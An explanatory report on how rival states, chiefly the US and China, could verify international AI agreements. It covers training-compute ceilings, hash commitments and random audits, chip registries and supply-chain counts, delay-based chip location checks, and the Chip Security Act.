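# Verifying AI Treaties Between Rival States: Hardware and Software Methods

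## What has to be verified, and between whom

Verification is the part of an international agreement that lets each party check whether the others keep it. For an agreement on AI, that could mean checking that a country has trained no model above an agreed size, or that it tested its models for certain dangers before releasing them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a good method should very probably detect a breach, and do so before the offending state gains a real advantage. The United States and China have no AI treaty with verification. In November 2026 they reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how it will work.

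A government that limits its own AI while unable to check on its rival may end up worse off than if it had done nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of carelessly built AI systems that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that took care on its own would still face the danger from everyone else's systems, and it would have weakened its own AI industry. JD Vance, the US vice president, voiced the same worry in a 2025 interview quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know whether the United States could, because China might carry on and leave Americans subject to "P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

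Without verification, governments are also more likely to use blunt measures. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern that buyers would use them for weapons or human rights abuses. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI chips, Shavit (2023) suggests that the two governments might avoid or reverse such bans if they could agree on permitted uses and check that Chinese companies kept to them.

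Experts disagree about whether anyone can build the equipment for this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) collected expert estimates for checks built into AI hardware that would satisfy rival states. The optimists expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

### Chips, data centres and models

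An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the chips set the weights by running the model on data and repeatedly making small adjustments, over weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question someone types.

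Most verification proposals focus on chips because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are much harder to monitor: they are easy to copy and take up almost no space. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. There are still many to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

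A treaty verified by monitoring chips can control only large amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to "large-scale" computing, meaning the amount that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Below that level, inspectors would have to examine small clusters and eventually home computers, and they could not distinguish small violations from measurement error. Shavit accepts a similar limit and notes that it leaves a gap, because once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware. The checks are therefore most useful before or during training.

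### Four claims to check

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state, together with its companies, whose data centres are being checked. The verifier is the state that checks them, or a body that acts for it. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

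Shavit describes the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes a state that openly abandons the treaty. Detection matters so much here because a high enough chance of being caught gives a covert adversary a reason to comply.

The prover first declares which large groups of AI chips exist on its territory and what they have computed, and supports this with model weights, training data, code and some intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider what a dishonest prover could do and derive four claims that the verifier has to test.

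| Claim | How a prover could break it | Main ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips did the declared work as stated | Report training on harmless text when the chips trained on weapons data | Re-run parts of the computation; compare the report with recorded data traffic |
| The declared models have the required properties | Report truthfully a model that fails a required safety test, and hope that nobody notices | Test the model in a secured facility |
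| Known data centres do nothing else | Report a site's chatbot service and omit the training run on its spare capacity | Measure power use and similar signals; compare the declared work with what the site could have done |
| No hidden data centres exist | Put chips in a building that the declaration omits | Track chips from the factory; inspect sites; use satellite images and intelligence |

If all four claims hold, they logically rule out any large violation. Any large computation is either declared or undeclared. If the prover declared it, the report may be false, or it may be true and describe something the treaty forbids. If the prover did not declare it, it ran at either a known site or a hidden one.

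A prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the four checks, and will choose the weakest. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a breach of each of three claims but only a 30% chance of catching a hidden data centre, the prover will hide a data centre. Money spent on raising the 95% to 99% is wasted until the search for hidden sites improves. Baker and colleagues note one exception. A prover could commit small breaches of two claims at once, say with some unreported chips and some unreported hours on reported ones, so that each breach stays under its threshold while the total exceeds the treaty's limit. To guard against this, they suggest setting the threshold for each claim at, for instance, half of what the treaty allows overall. They also want several independent kinds of evidence for every claim, which they arrange in six "layers" running from chip features to whistleblowers.

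Wasil and colleagues instead divide the problem into two categories, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They then consider what happens as algorithms improve and a dangerous model needs fewer chips. Inspectors watch each known chip individually, so monitoring it gets no harder. Hidden sites become harder to find because a small site looks like any other building and there are far more buildings of that size to search. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable before the other two tasks.

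That is a strong reason to treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, as the four-part division also does. The division has the further advantage of separating whether a report is true from whether what it describes is acceptable, since the two questions need different equipment. A verifier can establish that a model came from a particular training run by repeating parts of the run, but has to query the model to find out whether it can help design a pathogen.

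### Why uranium is easier to inspect

Shavit uses the usual precedent, nuclear inspection, to argue that verification of a dual-use technology is possible at all. The same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for power stations and for bombs, though making bomb material requires running them for longer and in a different configuration. States nevertheless agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and relied on the IAEA to check that civilian programmes stayed civilian.

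The nuclear parallel is weaker for the product itself. Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90% of the isotope uranium-235 and most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5%, so an inspector with a sample can measure the difference. But a forbidden AI model is a file of numbers on the same kind of disk as a permitted one. Shavit finds no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and at most the code and the data differ. After a training run, the chips start their next job and look the same as before. Ordinary commercial demand for these chips is also enormous, so owning many of them does not prove a violation. For this reason, Cankaya and colleagues call computing power much more dual-use than fissile material.

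Computation can leave a physical trace while it runs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and could tell training apart from the declared work, which was inference and idling. This could be very useful at a site that has promised to do no training. But the probe has to be in place while the chip is running, and Kimpson designed the test to separate training from other work, not to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one that uses the same code on different data.

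The record of the computation, meaning the code, training data, weights and outputs, does separate them. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a government may regard them as military secrets too. An inspector who counts missiles learns only their number, but one who copies a model's weights has the model. Declaring a data centre's location is less sensitive than declaring its use, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

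The verifier fears that the prover will forge records or keep some computations out of them, while the prover fears that the verifier will use inspection as cover for stealing models and data. Cankaya and colleagues set two matching requirements for a monitoring device. The prover must be unable to smuggle significant amounts of information past it, and the verifier must be unable to extract the prover's proprietary information from it. These requirements conflict, since nearly anything that gives the verifier a better view also gives it more to steal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a version of it, and part of the answer is the same in both fields. A sealed test examines the secret object and releases only a very short result, such as "pass" or "fail", which is too short to contain a model's weights.

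### Hash commitments and random checks

Almost every proposal uses two simple tools. One stops the prover from rewriting its records, and the other means the verifier doesn't have to read them all.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, or find a second file that gives the same code. This makes it possible to commit to a document without showing it. As a training run or an inference service proceeds, the verifier receives the hash of each record and notes the time, while the prover keeps the record itself. Months later the verifier picks a hash and demands the original. The prover brings it to a secure facility, where a computer hashes it again. If the codes match, the record is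 the one that existed at the earlier date. If they do not, or if the prover has lost the file, the verifier knows that something is wrong, and up to this point it has seen none of the contents. (A short or predictable record needs some random characters added before hashing, or else the verifier could hash guesses until one matched.)

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the prover committed to it. It doesn't show that the record is true, because a prover can commit to a false record. The verifier still has to test the contents, for example by repeating the computation that the record describes. This takes a lot of computing power, and a large data centre produces far too many records to test each one.

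Random sampling makes the cost bearable. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the records is false. One record drawn at random is sound with probability $1-p$. If the verifier draws $k$ records independently, all of them are sound with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Cankaya and colleagues work through the case where 0.1% of records are false. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a trillion. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of records that are false. If 1% are false, 320 checks give the same 96% chance; if 0.01% are false, it takes 32,000.

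Random checks favour the verifier when the breach is large. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, with records spread evenly among them, and a forbidden training run needs 5,000 of those chips. Then 5% of the records are false, and 63 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Shavit applies similar reasoning to the hardware and proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of the prover's chips for traces of forbidden training.

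This calculation depends on conditions that a real prover will try to undermine. The verifier must choose records at random, and only after the prover has committed to them, since a prover who can predict the choice will keep those records clean. Each check must also recognise a false record. If checks do so only half the time, the effective share of false records drops from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the same 3,200 checks have about an 80% chance of finding one. Sampling also can't detect activity that was never recorded. A prover who trains a model on undeclared chips, or on declared chips during unlogged hours, has falsified nothing in the pool, so $p$ and the chance of detection are both zero however many records the verifier draws.

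## Writing a rule that can be checked

Inspectors can recognise a false record only if the treaty defines a violation in terms of something they can observe, which a rule like "Do not build dangerous AI" does not do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to ban models based on their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Their treaty instead limits the amount of computing, which a verifier can estimate from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

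### Ceilings on training compute

The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. Other drafts allow much more. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues cite $10^{25}$ FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling", although they describe crossing it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of several proposals lists a ban at $10^{27}$ FLOP in two 2025 plans, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre. Both require a licence from $10^{25}$.

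To translate these numbers into hardware, suppose that an H100 does $4\times10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second during training, about 40% of its rated peak. A thousand H100s then do $4\times10^{17}$ per second, and a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes them

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4\times10^{17}} = 2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
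|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | 289 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | 79 years | 289 days |

At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. Many companies could therefore exceed the lowest ceiling, but only the owner of a very large data centre could exceed the highest.

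The ceilings would also affect the AI industry differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP. A ban at $10^{24}$ would forbid runs a hundredth of that size, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded that ceiling by mid-2025. A ban at $10^{27}$ would initially forbid no run that is known to have taken place. But the report also finds that the computing used for the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate developers would go from $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ in about 17 months.

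Nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and proposed thresholds vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier suggestions from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the proposal for $10^{21}$, a millionth of the ceiling in his later plan.

To enforce any of these ceilings, the verifier needs to know how much computing went into each model. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP must first report all its training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. This would reveal a lot to a rival, since inspectors would see the code even though the draft forbids them to take away data or storage devices.

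A developer could try to get around a ceiling by splitting one large run into several small ones. It might stop just below the limit, declare the half-trained model finished, and then use its weights to start a supposedly new model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests a check. Training normally starts from random weights, so the developer would declare a source of random numbers in advance, and the verifier would compare the model's first weights with it. Already trained weights would not match.

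The treaty also needs a rule for models already over the limit. Many of them are free to download, so nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues instead forbid anyone to train them further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

A rule must define even how to count FLOP, because chips compute faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days. At the slower speed assumed in the table, they would take 18 days.

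The proposal uses 16 H100s because that is the largest group of chips it would allow outside monitored sites. Even at the faster speed, such a group needs two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Limiting the size of unmonitored groups slows a forbidden run and gives the verifier more time to find it.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached similar scores and found a median of about tenfold. Its individual comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

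The differences matter a great deal for a treaty. Scher and colleagues require no oversight below $10^{22}$ FLOP. If a dangerous ability takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will reach that threshold in a little over four years. At tenfold a year this takes two years, and at sixtyfold less than fourteen months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

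A low ceiling might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from larger training runs, and less of it from new inventions than people thought. If so, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. A ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP would slow them less because it leaves room for runs to grow.

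Developers can also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. This can produce a powerful model for a fraction of the FLOP, as an article published by the law firm Cravath (2026) points out. Only the small model's training would count toward the ceiling, although much of its capability would come from the large model's training.

Spreading a training run over distant sites doesn't change its total computation, but it makes that total harder to detect. Training used to require very fast connections between chips, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the connection speed. In principle, the run of $10^{24}$ FLOP that takes 1,000 chips 29 days could take place in 63 rooms with 16 H100s each. Each room would be small enough to escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' limit.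 Their proposal forbids owners to link such groups of chips for a joint run, but the verifier could enforce this only after noticing that the rooms were working together. Slow connections would make the prover's training somewhat less efficient, though Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that the loss will be minimal.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Making the attempts is inference, so a site that does nothing else could look like a chatbot service while it supplies another site with training material. Scher and colleagues sensibly count reinforcement learning as training, but the verifier then has to find out which outputs were used for training. A ceiling on training also doesn't limit gains that need no further training. For example, a finished model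 often gives better answers when it uses more computing on each question.

The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise it whenever a model matches earlier test scores with less computing. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree. Either government could therefore block a revision that hurt its own companies. Lower ceilings also bring smaller sites under the treaty. *The Closing Window* predicts that this kind of control will become infeasible if a single consumer chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which requires quite different inspection methods.

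### Rules about running models

A treaty could ban all training, which would avoid having to decide how much is too much. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a temporary ban as the simplest first step for the American government. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run inference for customers. The verifier would need evidence that the chips ran existing models and never changed their weights, but wouldn't need to know what customers asked.

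The words "for customers" matter because a company that may do any kind of inference can have its models write code for the next model or generate text to train it on. Even answers to customers can become training data. An inference-only rule at one site is therefore weak unless the verifier also knows what happens at the prover's other sites.

Under an approved-models rule, data centres could run only models on a list kept by the two governments. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* includes such a rule among those that the United States and China might agree on, and extends it to models that a company uses only internally. The verifier needs a way to link a site's outputs to a model on the list. For the simplest version, Harack and colleagues think the prover could just declare a fingerprint of the model, such as a hash of its weights, and the identity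 of the chips that run it.

Tests before deployment require more evidence to verify, because the verifier has to know that the tested model is the one in use and that nobody has trained it further since. Cankaya would also have companies report the software around a model, which can give it tools and abilities that it lacked in the test. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of, so they prefer a ceiling as the main rule and use tests to adjust it.

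Rules about what people do with an approved model are much harder to check. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. Its output could be identical whether a company is testing its own defences or a criminal is planning an attack. A small amount of use can also do great harm, and random sampling is unlikely to catch it. If ten conversations in a billion help someone to build a weapon, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.003% chance of including any of them. A verifier would instead have to screen most or all of the conversations automatically, with software that both governments accept.

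### AI in weapons

Harack and colleagues compare how well states could verify different kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. They judge that rules for computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be by then. A crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

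Drones are harder to inspect than data centres, which stay in one place and whose owners can keep records for later inspection. A drone moves around, and its owner can install different software the day after an inspector leaves. Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle, because almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed a form of inspection that would greatly reduce what a drone's owner has to reveal. If the rule is that only a human may decide to fire, inspectors would examine the part of the drone that controls firing and trace where its instructions come from. They would leave the rest closed, including the operating system, and assume that it contains AI. If the command to fire can come from any closed part, the drone fails the inspection. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept even this limited inspection.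 They also note that a state could get around the rule by having an automated system somewhere else send the command by radio. The drone would then depend on a connection that an enemy can jam, so the rule would still have some effect.

The weapon could also record its actions and commit to the records with hashes. The owner would reveal the records to a neutral body later, perhaps after a war. This needs no exotic technology, but it could expose a lot about how an army fights. A check made years later can also only help deter or punish violations.

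The American-Chinese understanding on keeping humans in military decisions belongs to this difficult group. A ceiling on training is easier to check, even for military models, because an army needs a data centre to train a large model, and Harack and colleagues designed their methods with secret military computing in mind. If the treaty doesn't exempt military data centres, each government could check how the other trains its biggest military models long before it could check what the other's drones do.

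### Capping the share spent on improving AI

Several recent proposals would slow AI development without stopping it, by limiting how much of a company's computing goes into making AI more capable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours a conditional version. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed an agreed threshold would then get incentives to move computing to other work, such as serving customers.

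*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed plan for checking such shares, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company first logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and whether the output feeds into training. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to "capabilities R&D", meaning work that makes AI more capable. The company publishes the share of compute in each category, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

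In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on detecting misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% stands idle. (The published shares add up to 98%.) They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and would use the year to prepare something more durable.

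Computing jobs are hard to classify. Larsen and Dean count any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and they admit that they cannot define this crisply. For instance, a test for dangerous abilities may also show developers what to improve. Larsen and Dean argue that the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the remaining computing to advance capabilities much. But someone has to judge the same borderline cases to know whether that condition holds. An auditor inside a company can ask the researchers what a job was for. Between rival governments, every doubtful job could lead to an accusation, and the verifier might have to read the prover's most valuable research to settle it.

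To avoid much of the sorting, Lifland and colleagues would require a company to use at least, say, 70% of its computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. A company that used the safety research share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. Publication would work less well for military research, which no government will publish.

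Another of their options is to let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. Hash commitments suit this rule well because a dated hash proves that the weights existed by that date. The verifier would still have to distinguish AI research from other uses of newer models.

A cap on shares has two further weaknesses as a treaty rule. First, it limits only a proportion, so a country that doubles its stock of chips can double its research without breaking the rule. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million H100s could devote 150,000 to capabilities work, enough for a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in a little over six months. Second, a site can secretly use chips that it reports as idle. If a site with 100,000 H100s does this with 7% of them, those 7,000 chips can do $10^{24}$ FLOP in about four days. The verifier therefore needs to independently measure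 the site's total computing.

### How detailed the rules should be

Cankaya thinks totals, such as a model's training FLOP or a site's split between training and inference, reveal too little about whether the site runs unapproved models or uses approved ones for forbidden purposes. Cankaya therefore wants equipment that captures enough evidence to identify every pass of data through a model. The verifier would hold only hashes of this evidence and test random samples of it.

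There is still a good case for simpler rules. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with the rules that take the least preparation and moving to more precise ones later. Harack and colleagues add that blunt limits, such as a cap on how many chips an owner may connect, reveal almost nothing secret and so are easier for governments to accept. But these limits also hamper permitted work, and they make large models slower and more expensive to train without preventing anyone from training them.

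The two positions are closer than they look, because a simple rule can still need detailed evidence. "Inference only" is a simple rule, but a prover with a strong motive to cheat will try to make training look like inference, and coarse measurements may not reveal the difference. For a first treaty, a simple rule with a wide safety margin seems the better choice, since officials on both sides can understand it and only a large breach would matter. If recording equipment like Cankaya's were installed under that treaty, it could also be used to verify stricter rules later without new hardware. But both governments would have to allow their data centres to be fitted with equipment that records far more than the first treaty requires.

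## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

Recording equipment in a data centre can monitor only the chips in that data centre. Each government therefore needs a list of the other's chips, and some reason to believe the list is complete, before it checks what the chips do.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech first step that governments could take immediately. Each country declares its AI chips and their locations. Foreign inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to check that declared chips aren't moved. The results go into a registry. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an entry might hold the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and its location. Every new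 chip would get an entry at the factory. Inspectors would also have to watch owners destroy broken chips, because otherwise a country could report working chips as scrap.

The registry turns the search for hidden chips into a subtraction. If factories have made $P$ chips, inspectors have counted $D$ at declared sites and owners have provably destroyed $R$, the number unaccounted for is

$$U = P - D - R.$$

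The weakness is that $P$ is very large, so a small percentage error in it leaves room for a large violation. In a world stock of 20.2 million chips, a 1% error is 202,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and they worked together, they could do $10^{24}$ FLOP, the strictest proposed ceiling, in about three and a half hours.

Scher and Thiergart still expect counting chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because chips all come from a few factories. A covert data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so the verifier might have to find dozens of small ones.

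### What the factories can show

Koopmanschap and Barten list the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

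Inspectors could count at each of these points and compare the results. Suppose an AI chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered six million. If the declared output is 900,000 chips, 600,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. To hide those chips, a cheater would have to falsify the records of several companies in different countries.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave this system, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough today because there are so few factories that governments could, in the worst case, stop all production.

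Their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The supply chain favours the United States, because the companies at its bottlenecks are in the United States or in places with close American ties. The United States could probably get their delivery records, but China would have to trust records from its rival's partners or send its own inspectors to factories in Taiwan, which would be politically very difficult.

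### Chinese, smuggled and older chips

The narrow points matter less for chips that China makes itself, which are taking a growing share of its market. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei admits that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports expectations that these two companies will take much more of the AI server market. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) relays an even bolder forecast from analysts. These are all market shares, but a verifier needs the number of chips. Foreign suppliers' records may also become less useful for estimating that number. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil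 China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that Huawei is developing its own memory and plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027.

A treaty could monitor future Chinese chip production by letting inspectors into the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Past production is a bigger problem, because inspectors who arrive in 2027 would have only the factory's own records of what it made in 2026.

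Smuggling makes the starting count even less certain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is true, even the most important factory in the supply chain did not know who its customers were. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips that still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China indisputable but its exact volume unknown.

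### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every chip often, so several proposals would have the chips help confirm where they are. Satellite navigation is a poor way to do this because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The signals are also easy to fake, which IAPS says can be done for as little as $200.

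Measuring delay is safer. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The server confirms the signature and notes how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time $t$ sets a limit on the distance $d$:

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the signal's speed, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is within 150 km. Light in glass fibre travels at only about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to 100 km. In practice the chip will be even closer, because cables take detours and signing takes time.

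A cheater can delay a reply but can't send it before the message arrives, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be far away, the network might be congested, or the owner might have added a delay. The verifier therefore needs landmarks close to the chips. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km.

Some of them can also give a wrong answer, because they convert delay into distance using typical internet speeds. If the software assumes 50 km per millisecond of delay, it will place a chip that replies after 10 milliseconds 500 km away. But over a private fibre line without congestion or detours, the chip could be 1,000 km away. The verifier can avoid this error by assuming the fastest possible signal, but then each reply narrows down the location less.

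Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it can put a copy in a cheap device next to the landmark. That device will then answer in place of the chip, which can be anywhere.

The method was designed for export controls, which require less precise locations than a treaty does. An American official checking whether a chip sold to Malaysia has gone to China may only need to know its location to within several hundred kilometres. A treaty verifier needs to know that the chip is in the declared building, and a location accurate to within 100 km can't confirm that. A reply also doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it remotely. Chips that never entered the registry send no reply, and neither do those in a military facility cut off from the internet. If a registered chip stops replying, however, inspectors have a reason to visit.

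IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It considers delay checks the best available way to verify location when physical inspections follow up the leads, but warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. It favours them mainly because they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. For a treaty, delay checks would be a cheap addition to cameras and visits.

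### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has part of the technology. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), a Reuters report, describes optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 under the name Fleet Intelligence and presents it as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health of their chips. It could show which country a chip is in, but a smuggler can leave it off. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

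The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

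On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for companies to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) identifies the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control bills in the package. The House had not yet voted on the package.

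The requirements may turn out to be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gave the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and let it choose from several, including delay checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that owners can move chips before an audit they expect, so visits need to be random or at very short notice. The source is a blog post by someone with no legal training, but the objection is sound and applies equally to treaty inspections.

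Even a strict version would cover only part of what a treaty needs. The committee's text applied to chips that leave the United States, so it would give China no information about the chips in American data centres, and give the United States little about chips made in China. Another part of the package would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If China buys fewer American chips legally, fewer chips in China will carry American tracking software.

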